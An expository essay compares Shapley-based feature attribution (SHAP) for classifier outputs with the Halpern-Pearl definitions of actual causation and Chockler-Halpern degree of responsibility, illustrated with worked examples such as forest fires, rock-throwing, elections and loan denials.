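# Actual causation and degree of responsibility as alternatives to Shapley feature attribution

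## What does a Shapley attribution say about a single output?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of values and returns a label. A bank might use one that takes four features, an applicant's age, income, requested amount and number of recent credit inquiries, and returns 1 to deny the loan or 0 to grant it. The instance is the applicant whose output someone wants to explain, together with that applicant's actual feature values. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual case, in which a customer asks why the bank's model denied their loan application. The customer wants a local explanation, which concerns this single decision. A developer or an auditor would more often want a global explanation, which covers the whole model. A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives every feature a numerical score,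 so the bank can tell the customer which feature scored highest.

In general terms, the customer is asking which features made this output happen. Scores that answer this question can measure different things, and *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2023) surveys two kinds. The first uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over groups of features. The second comes from work on actual causation, the study of when one particular event caused another, and grades each feature value by its responsibility for the output. Shapley-based scores are more familiar in machine learning.

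### The value of a game to a player

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied a different problem in *A value for n-person games* (1953), namely how much taking part in a game is worth to a player. A cooperative game has a set of players and a function v that assigns a worth to every coalition, or subset of the players. A coalition's worth is what its members could earn together and divide, and the empty coalition is worth 0. A player's contribution is hard to measure because it depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a left-hand glove adds nothing to a group that has no right-hand glove but a good deal to a group that has one.

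Shapley's solution averages over that dependence. Sergiu Hart, in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, pictures the players entering a room one at a time in random order. As each player enters, the worth of the group in the room changes by some amount, and the player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For player i in a game with n players, this comes to

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

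where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S enter before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms (his own paper counts three, because it folds the null-player condition into efficiency):

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the full coalition.
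- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition have the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.
- Additivity: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's values in each.

Hart's proof sketch starts with a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains everyone in some group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes the players' values in it too.

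### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models under the name SHAP. The players are now the features. A coalition is a set of features that stay at the instance's values while the rest vary, and its worth is the model's expected output under that condition:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x is the instance, and X is a random input from a background distribution, often the training data. The expectation is needed because most models cannot run on an input with missing features. A feature's SHAP score is its Shapley value in this game.

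Bertossi and colleagues give the orderings reading. Start with no features known, so that the best available figure is the average output E[f(X)]. Then reveal the instance's features one by one. The expected output moves at each step and arrives at f(x) once every feature is in place. A feature's contribution in that order is the size of the step at which it came in, and its SHAP score is the average of those steps over all orders. The steps in any one order add up to the whole distance, so the scores do too:

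Σ φᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

By the efficiency axiom, the scores add up to the output minus the average output, which is the worth of the empty coalition. A score is negative when the feature value tends to lower the output. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so exact scores can take a lot of computation.

Lundberg and Lee defend the choice with their own uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only the Shapley formula satisfies three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores add up as just described, and missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency, which matters most in practice, means that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. A method without this property could lower a feature's score after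 a change that made the model rely on the feature more.

A classifier with two binary features is small enough to work through in full. Suppose the classifier is f = x1 AND x2, which outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the instance is (1,1). In the background distribution, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

- With neither feature fixed, one of the four equally likely inputs gives a 1, so the empty coalition is worth 1/4.
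- With x1 fixed at 1, the output is 1 whenever the coin for x2 lands on 1, so {x1} is worth 1/2.
- By the same reasoning {x2} is worth 1/2.
- With both fixed the output is 1.

There are two orders in which the features can come in.

| Order | Step for x1 | Step for x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, then x2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

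The two scores add up to 3/4, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 1/4. Whichever feature is added second raises the expected output more, because it completes the pair, and averaging over the orders gives both features the same score. The documentation of the SHAP software library includes the same case, using a small decision tree and two extra features that the tree does not use. The library returns 0.375 for each of the two features that matter and 0 for the others. When all features are 0, it returns −0.125 for each of the two, because the output of 0 is 1/4 below the average.

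### What the background distribution does

Every coalition value except the last depended on the assumption of fair coins. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows how much the choice of background can matter. The data are a stylised version of the Titanic disaster in which all women and children survive and all adult men die, so the model computes "young OR female". The instance is a young boy, whose output is 1, and only the background group changes.

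| Background group | Average output | Score for being young | Score for being male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All passengers | 0.76 | 0.385 | −0.145 |
| Those who died | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 1 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of these rows is a mistake, because each compares the boy with a different group. The comparison with all passengers explains how he differs from a typical person on board, and the comparison with those who died explains why he lived. The library's developers concede that one could argue being male should have no impact in the first row, given that the boy is young. They reply that a SHAP score also accounts for a feature's effect when the other features are unknown.

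A background distribution is useful because it keeps rare exceptions from dominating the explanation of an output. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a bank customer, Alice, who was denied a loan, and an earlier customer who got one and differed from her only in being born in Luxembourg. Changing Alice's birthplace to Luxembourg would change the output, but her birthplace is still a poor explanation of the denial, because nearly all the other customers who differed from her only in birthplace were also denied.

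### Two ways of averaging

A second choice, not visible in the formula for v(S), is how to fill in the features outside the coalition. The conditional method draws them only from members of the background who share the coalition's values, while the interventional method draws them from the whole background. The two methods agree when the features are independent, as the coins were, but their results can differ greatly when the features are correlated.

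Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple example. Suppose f returns x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data, with the values 0 and 1 equally common. The average output is 1/2. At the instance (1,1), under the conditional method, knowing that x2 is 1 implies that x1 is also 1, so the coalition {x2} has value 1 and both features score 1/4. Under the interventional method, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional scores are right because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they represent, so a test of one input's effect should set that input and leave the others as they were.

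Strictly, the conditional result does not violate the null-player axiom, although it appears to. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the axioms constrain the game v, and a feature that f ignores can still affect v. In their diabetes example, a linear model ignores seven of its ten features, and all seven get non-zero conditional scores. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness theorem no longer singles out one explanation, because there are many ways to build a game from a model and these give very different scores.

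Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the interventional and conditional methods suit different purposes. The interventional method has a drawback too, since it runs the model on combinations of values that could never occur together. To see which scores would serve rejected borrowers better, they trained a default-risk model on data from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. For a case where the model was only a means of learning about the world, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and ranked the genes. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had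 left out but that were correlated with genes it used.

Researchers use both the conditional and interventional forms. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation but often approximate it by treating the features as independent, which amounts to the interventional method. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. The interventional form seems better suited to explaining what made a classifier produce an output, because a feature that the classifier never uses cannot have affected that output.

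### Moving an output and bringing it about

An interventional SHAP score is a share of the gap between this output and an average one. People seem to find the Shapley way of dividing such a gap natural. In a user study for *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 participants looked at a small decision tree for disease risk. A patient's fever and cough had raised the risk from an expected 20 to 80, and the participants had to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This supports averaging, but the participants were asked only to divide up a departure from the average, not to say what caused the risk of 80.

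A rejected borrower may need to know what would have changed the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, consider an applicant who learns that income and loan amount had the largest weights in a denial. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both would have had to change, or whether even that would have fallen short. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also show that a feature with a large weight for the model's prediction may have no effect on the resulting decision. They do not count this against SHAP, because it was not designed to explain decisions.

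The AND classifier shows how the two questions differ when one coin is biased. Suppose x1 is 1 for 99 per cent of the background population and x2 is still a fair coin. The average output is now 0.495, and at (1,1) the SHAP scores are 0.0075 for x1 and 0.4975 for x2, a ratio of about 66 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi treat such unequal scores as a failure of symmetry, because the two features play identical roles in the function. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with them, because a value further from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from its own mean. Their defence is sound if the question is why this output is higher than average, since almost everyone has x1 = 1 and x2 therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference. But both values were necessary for the output at (1,1). Changing either one alone makes the classifier return 0, however common each value is in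 the population.

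## When is a feature value an actual cause of an output?

Under the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide whether one event caused another, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Applying the test to the AND classifier means checking whether changing one feature would change the output. At (1,1), changing either feature to 0 would change the output, so both feature values pass. The test requires only the instance and a model that can run on altered values, not a background distribution.

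An OR classifier, which returns 1 if at least one of its two features is 1, is a harder case. At (1,1), changing either value alone leaves the output at 1, so neither value passes the test and the output would seem to have no cause.

### Two stories that defeat the but-for test

The same difficulty arises outside machine learning. Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match would have been enough to burn it down. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a version of this story. Neither match is a but-for cause, because the other would still have burned the forest. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are present, each is enough for the outcome, and none blocks the others.

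In preemption, one potential cause brings about the outcome and stops another from doing so. In the standard example, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though Suzy clearly broke the bottle and Billy did not.

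Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a fix in 2001, in the first version of *Causes and Explanations*, which was to run the but-for test in a slightly altered situation. If the second arsonist drops no match, for instance, the fire does depend on the first. But it is hard to decide which alterations to allow. Removing Billy's throw makes the shattering depend on Suzy's, as it should, but removing Suzy's throw makes it depend on Billy's, which did not cause it.

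### Causal models and interventions

Halpern and Pearl define actual causes within a causal model, which consists of variables and equations. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, while the exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. Halpern considers only acyclic models, in which no variable affects itself through other variables, so a context determines the value of every variable in the model.

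The model of the fire has three endogenous variables: M1 and M2 for the two matches, and F for the fire. Its equation is F = M1 ∨ M2, where ∨ means "or". In the context considered here, both arsonists drop their matches.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and discards its equation. This changes the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare the equations to assignment statements in a programming language, which run in only one direction. Dropping a match starts a fire, but starting a fire some other way does not make anyone drop a match. They also argue that defining causation with a causal model is not circular, because the model records what would happen under each possible intervention, and which event actually caused which is a separate question.

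A lot depends on the choice of variables. With variables only for the two throws (ST and BT) and the shattering (BS), the bottle's equation is BS = ST ∨ BT. That is the fire's equation with different names, so no definition that works from equations and values alone could separate Suzy from Billy. The missing information is that only one rock hit. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

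- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH

### The three conditions

Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: some change to X makes φ false, given certain permitted adjustments to other variables.
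- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X meets AC2 by itself.

AC3 excludes irrelevant factors from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The definition has three versions, which share AC1 and AC3 but differ in the adjustments AC2 permits. In the original 2001 version, the other variables can take any values, including ones they never had. A second clause, which rules out Billy's throw as a cause, requires that φ still hold under the adjustment when X has its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. If the adjustment is that Suzy does not throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw. But BH was actually 0, and resetting it to 0 leaves the bottle intact even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the clause.

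Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case in which this clause was too weak. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because the death would depend on it if B shot and C did not. The updated definition, in the 2005 published version of *Causes and Explanations*, requires φ (here, the prisoner's death) to still hold when only part of this hypothetical change is made. If C does not shoot and B still holds fire, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

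Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler. The other variables can only keep the values they actually had. AC2 becomes: there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w*, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

The condition holds if, in model M and context u, changing X to x′ while holding the witness set W at its actual values prevents the outcome φ. If W is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. Halpern no longer needs the second clause, because when X and W both have their actual values, nothing has changed and φ follows from AC1.

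He adds the restriction because people who blame Suzy point to what happened, which is that her rock hit and Billy's did not. The restriction also helps with examples that have no hidden mechanism. In one, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1, and lights if at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1 and the other two, B and C, are at −1. Intuitively, A contributes nothing. Both earlier versions count A as a cause, because the light would have depended on A if B had been at 1. The modified version does not allow B to be set to 1 when testing A, so A is not a cause.

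Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier versions, a result that *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) repeats. The lamp example shows that the converse is false. The modified version is also easier to compute, and recent work on classifiers tends to adopt it. For example, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses it.

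### The fire and the bottle under the modified definition

The first match alone is not a cause of the fire. It satisfies AC1, because the match was dropped and the forest burned. It fails AC2, because the second match still starts the fire when M1 is set to 0. Holding M2 at its actual value of 1 doesn't change this, and neither does holding any other variable at its actual value. For the same reason, the second match alone is not a cause either.

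Setting both M1 and M2 to 0 prevents the fire with an empty witness set, so the pair meets AC2. Neither match meets AC2 alone, so the pair also meets AC3. The pair is therefore the cause of the fire, and each match is part of that cause. If the forest had been so damp that both matches were needed, each would have been a cause by itself and the pair would have failed AC3. The modified definition thus distinguishes cases where either match was enough from cases where both were needed. The two earlier versions do not, since they make each match a cause in both cases. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense, and Kelly and Chockler, by convention, count part of a cause as a cause.

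The bottle takes one more step, because there is now something worth holding fixed.

| Situation | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is the ordinary but-for test, which Suzy's throw fails because Billy's rock hits instead. In the third row, BH keeps its actual value and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause with witness set {BH}. No such row exists for Billy's throw, because if he does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits, whichever variables are held at their actual values. His throw is not part of a larger cause either, because any set containing both throws includes Suzy's throw, which meets AC2 by itself.

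These verdicts depend on the model as well as on the function from throws or matches to outcome. Halpern shows this with a match and a lightning strike, and the same holds for two matches. Adding a variable B for "the second match burns the forest without the first", with B = ¬M1 ∧ M2 and F = M1 ∨ B, does not change the outcome for any combination of matches. But B was actually 0, and if it is held at 0 while the first match is removed, the forest does not burn. The first match is now a cause by itself, and the second is no longer part of any cause. Halpern considers this desirable, arguing that someone who puts B in the model cares whether the first match was responsible. As a result, two people who agree on the output for every input can still disagree about the cause.

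### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), Halpern concluded that there must be more to causality than the structural equations, even when the variables are well chosen. One of the examples that led him to this view concerns an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true, so the equation and its values are the same as for the fire with two matches. The antidote is therefore a cause under the two earlier versions of the definition and part of a cause under the modified one.

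Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ranking. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables, and the ranking orders worlds by how closely they match what is typical, expected or required by some norm. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one. For the antidote to be part of a cause, the witness must be a world where the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. That world is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote is not part of a cause. For the fire, the corresponding world is one where nobody drops a match, which is normal, so the arsonists remain responsible.

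One drawback of a strict threshold is that a gardener who waters her plants as usual would not count as a cause of their survival, because a world where she neglects them is less normal than the actual one. Halpern and Hitchcock also propose a graded form, which compares causes by their most normal witnesses. This form helps explain disagreements. If a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers in a heatwave and they die, people differ over whether the neighbour caused it. They may agree on the equations but disagree about which worlds are more normal. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) answers the complaint that this makes causation subjective by arguing that the causal model remains the objective core.

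In their review of Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) argue that appealing to normality can overturn the results it was meant to preserve. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a possible world in which Billy, an accurate thrower, throws at an intact bottle and does not hit it. If that world is abnormal, her throw alone is no longer a cause, and only the two throws together are. Halpern answers in the book that this world does not seem so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour find this answer too convenient, which seems right, since the accuracy of Billy's aim is part of the story.

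For a classifier, a normality ranking would serve part of the purpose that a background distribution serves in SHAP, since both rely on a judgement of what is ordinary. Alice's birthplace, for example, was a but-for cause of her loan denial, but someone who ranked a birth in Luxembourg as abnormal could exclude it as a cause. The ranking admits or excludes whole witnesses, whereas SHAP takes a weighted average of every case.

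### An objection from sufficiency

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, makes a more basic criticism of how Halpern and Pearl arrived at their definitions. Many philosophers and lawyers start from the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which counts a condition as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. Each match passes, since each was enough by itself. Pearl began from the same intuition, but Beckers complains that he and Halpern then abandoned it and revised the definition whenever someone found a new counterexample. Beckers argues that this strategy is unlikely to settle anything, because there are too many examples and even more conflicting intuitions.

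Beckers instead defines six senses in which values can be causally sufficient for an outcome and combines each with two readings of "necessary", which gives twelve definitions of causation. One is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition. Under that definition, the candidate cause and the witness set together produce the outcome in the actual context, and a different value of the candidate with the same witness set does not. Beckers himself offers this equivalence as a reply to the objection, and it is a good one, but it applies only to the 2015 version of the definition and not to the two earlier versions.

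Beckers still prefers another of the twelve definitions, which has a stricter sense of sufficiency. The sufficient set must guarantee the outcome through a chain of variables, and each link must hold regardless of the values of variables outside the chain. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader shoots a victim and orders an obedient follower to shoot at the same time. Either shot would have killed the victim. Under the modified definition, the leader's action is a but-for cause because neither would have fired without it, but the follower's shot is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". Beckers's preferred definition counts both shots as causes.

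Halpern accepted the verdict when Rosenberg and Glymour put it to him, and they grant that it is right for machines. If one stuck component forces another into the wrong state, the first is the root cause and the one to replace. Explaining a classifier is arguably closer to diagnosing a machine than to convicting a gang, so the example is less damaging here than in a theory of moral blame. The general question is still unsettled. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as the most influential account, but notes that new proposals and counterexamples keep appearing and that some authors now favour having several definitions.

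### A classifier as a causal model

Applying this to a classifier requires only a very simple causal model. The features and the output are endogenous variables, and the classifier itself is the output's equation. The context sets the features to the instance's values. There are no other variables, so this is an input-output causal model. Anyone who can run the classifier on altered inputs can use the model without looking inside the classifier.

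If the inputs are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them leaves the others as they were, AC2 of the modified definition requires only that some change to the features in X alters the output, and AC3 requires that no smaller set of changes would. This is because the witness set W, which is held fixed while X changes, can always be empty, by an argument that Chockler and Halpern use in a proof. W cannot include the output, since holding the output fixed would keep it from changing. So W contains only other features, and holding these fixed adds nothing because changing X does not affect them.

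The actual causes of an output are therefore the minimal sets of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while the other features stay fixed. Researchers in logic-based explanation call such a set a contrastive explanation, and Kelly and Chockler define the term the same way. At (1,1), the AND classifier has two such sets, {x1} and {x2}, while the OR classifier has only {x1, x2}, just as the pair of matches was the cause of the fire.

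Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives an example with four binary features, the instance (1,0,0,1) and the output 0. Changing x1 alone alters the output. Changing x2 alone does not, and neither does changing x3 and x4 together, but changing all three does. This makes {x3, x4} a contingency set for x2, a set of other features that must change before changing x2 can alter the output. The features in a contingency set are changed from their actual values, unlike those in a witness set. A feature's degree of responsibility depends on the size of its smallest contingency set. Bertossi adds that someone has to decide which features can be changed. If x3 always had to be 0, it could not belong to a contingency set.

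Even a vote cast against an outcome can be part of a cause of it, as an example with five voters shows. Ranch hands vote on whether to stay by the campfire (0) or go on a round-up (1). If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first vote decides. Otherwise the majority decides. The votes are (1,1,0,0,0), so the outcome is 1. Changing the first vote changes the outcome to 0, so that vote is a cause. Changing only the second does not, because the last four then agree against the first, which still decides the outcome. Changing the second and third together produces a majority for 0, so that pair is also a cause, as is the second vote with the fourth or fifth. All five votes are therefore parts of causes.

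Halpern and Beckers both think only the first two votes should count as causes. Halpern adds variables for which of the three rules decided the vote. Beckers claims his definition excludes the three dissenters without added variables, but this seems wrong. The first vote and the three dissenting votes guarantee the outcome whatever the second voter does, and they no longer guarantee it if one dissenter switches, so each dissenter is a necessary element of a sufficient set.

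Beckers's definition and the modified one pick out the same feature values for every classifier with independent inputs. If a feature belongs to a minimal set of changes, fixing it and all the features outside the set guarantees the output, because by minimality changing only the other members cannot alter it. If that feature can change too, the output is no longer guaranteed. The argument also works in reverse. The choice between the definitions therefore matters only when the model contains intermediate variables or dependent inputs.

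A model without intermediate variables cannot represent preemption. Suzy's throw counted as a cause because we could hold BH at 0, and an input-output model has no such variable. Cases like the bank in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026), which checks credit scores only for male applicants, therefore need a model with intermediate variables.

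### When the inputs are not independent

Kelly and Chockler describe causal independence as the standard assumption in all black-box explanation tools. It clearly holds for Boolean formulas, whose variables can be set separately. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, rely on it there but warn that for tabular or spectral data it is an approximation and may give inaccurate results. Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about images. They imagine an image that counts as "active" if either of two coupled pixels is on, where turning on the first pixel switches off the second even if the second pixel's power is on. This example has the same structure as the story of Suzy and Billy, and the minimal sets of changes no longer capture the causes.

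Whether the assumption is acceptable depends on what the explanation is about. A program's inputs can always be set separately, as Janzing and colleagues argued in support of the interventional form of SHAP, so the input-output model is sound as an account of what the program did with the values it received. The assumption becomes a problem when the features stand for things in the applicant's life that affect one another. Suppose that a bank denies a loan to anyone with missed payments or a low credit rating, and that an applicant has both because the missed payments lowered the rating. In the input-output model, the two together are the cause of the denial, and each is part of that cause. If we add an equation that makes the rating depend on the payments, the case has the same structure as the gang example. The missed payments are then a but-for cause, and the low rating is not even part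 of a cause. An auditor checking the bank's program would want the first answer, while the second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have led to a loan.

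## How is responsibility graded, and does the grade match human judgement?

The Halpern–Pearl definitions sort feature values into causes and non-causes, but some causes are closer to being decisive than others. Changing one feature value might have reversed a loan denial by itself, while changing another would have done so only if three other values had also changed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed grading causes by how many other changes are needed.

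### Counting the changes

The degree of responsibility of a value X = x for an outcome is 0 if X = x is not a cause of it. If it is a cause, the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the size of the smallest contingency set, the other variables that must change first. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people have to switch before one voter's choice becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. After a vote of 1001–0, the degree would be 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

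This version of the measure applies to the original Halpern–Pearl definition. For the modified definition, Halpern's book *Actual Causality* defines the degree as 1 divided by the combined size of the cause and its witness set, using whichever cause containing X = x makes that total smallest. After the 11–0 vote, any six votes form a cause with an empty witness set, which again gives 1/6. In the forest fire, each match gets 1/2 if either match was enough, and 1 if the fire needed both.

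The two counts can differ when the model has intermediate variables. Suzy's throw is a cause with the witness set {BH}, so the modified count gives her 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's count gives her 1, because it doesn't treat keeping BH at its actual value as a change. Chockler and Halpern were uneasy about relying on a world in which Billy misses. If that world is ruled out as unreasonable, Billy's throw has to be removed instead, and Suzy's degree drops to 1/2.

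In a classifier with independent inputs, where no witness set is needed, a feature's degree under the modified definition is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it. For the five ranch hands, the first voter's vote has degree 1 and each of the other four votes has degree 1/2. The second voter, who voted for the round-up, gets the same degree as the three who voted against it.

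### Responsibility when the facts are uncertain

A degree of responsibility assumes that the equations and the context are known. To judge a person's conduct, Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

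Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it, and from what time. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that kills people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of this side effect, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer might argue that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had. Chockler and Halpern note that, depending on the legal theory, the relevant beliefs may be those a person had, should have had, or holds after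 the event.

Like a SHAP score, degree of blame is a probability-weighted average, but of responsibility rather than the model's output. Explaining a classifier's output for one known instance involves no uncertainty, so degree of responsibility is mostly sufficient in the literature on classifiers.

### What the grade ignores

Degree of responsibility runs from 0 to 1, so unlike a SHAP score, it can't be negative. A vote for the losing candidate gets 0, the same as the vote of someone in another country.

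The degrees also violate the efficiency axiom because they have no fixed total. They add up to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote. A voter's degree is therefore not a share of a fixed total, and several people can each be fully responsible for the same result.

The degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency set, not on how many sets of that size exist. After the 11–0 vote, the five others who must switch can be chosen in 252 ways, but the degree would still be 1/6 if there were only one. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a related limitation. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election have degree 1, yet a winning voter in the larger election might object that 99 others voted the same way. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

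Their paper also describes a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weighting the variables so that the first person gets a higher degree. But by their definition both degrees are 1, because the porch would have stood without either load. Their weighted formula divides the weight of the candidate cause by that weight plus the weight of the contingency set. Since no contingency is needed, it also gives each person 1. The weights would distinguish the two people if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, so that either load was enough to collapse it. The degrees would then be 900/1000 and 100/1000.

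### Sharing causes out by Shapley value

Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value as a possible way to distinguish the 1–0 voter from the 100–99 voter. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, define such a measure for agents who act in turn or at the same time. They find the minimal groups that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their strategies, and prove that this condition is the but-for test applied to groups. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains one of these minimal groups and 0 otherwise, and each agent's responsibility is their Shapley value in that game.

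One of their examples is a car accident with three victims and four bystanders, who arrive one after another and can each help one victim. The first bystander helps. The second and third do nothing, whatever the others do, and the fourth would have helped only if the third had. As a result, not every victim is saved. The third bystander could have changed this alone, because the fourth would have followed. The second and fourth could have changed it together. If the bystanders join a coalition in random order, the third gives it the power to save everyone in two thirds of the orders, which are those where the second and fourth have not both joined already. The third bystander's responsibility is therefore 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give 1 to the third and 1/2 each to the second and fourth.

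Baier and colleagues criticise the older measure for depending only on the smallest group an agent belongs to. In another of their games, the minimal groups are {1,3} and {2,3}. The older measure would give all three players a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 is in both groups. The Shapley shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

Sharing has a cost too, which shows up when both rules are applied to the elections and the fires.

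| Case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning voter, 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning voter, 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |
| Winning voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Winning voter, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each match, both needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each match, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley shares differ between the first two rows, as Chockler and Halpern wanted, but are the same in the last two, because the total is always 1 and the two matches are interchangeable. The degree of responsibility shows whether removing one match would have prevented the fire, but the share does not. Baier and colleagues say that their shares are for comparing agents within one play of a game, not for comparing outcomes.

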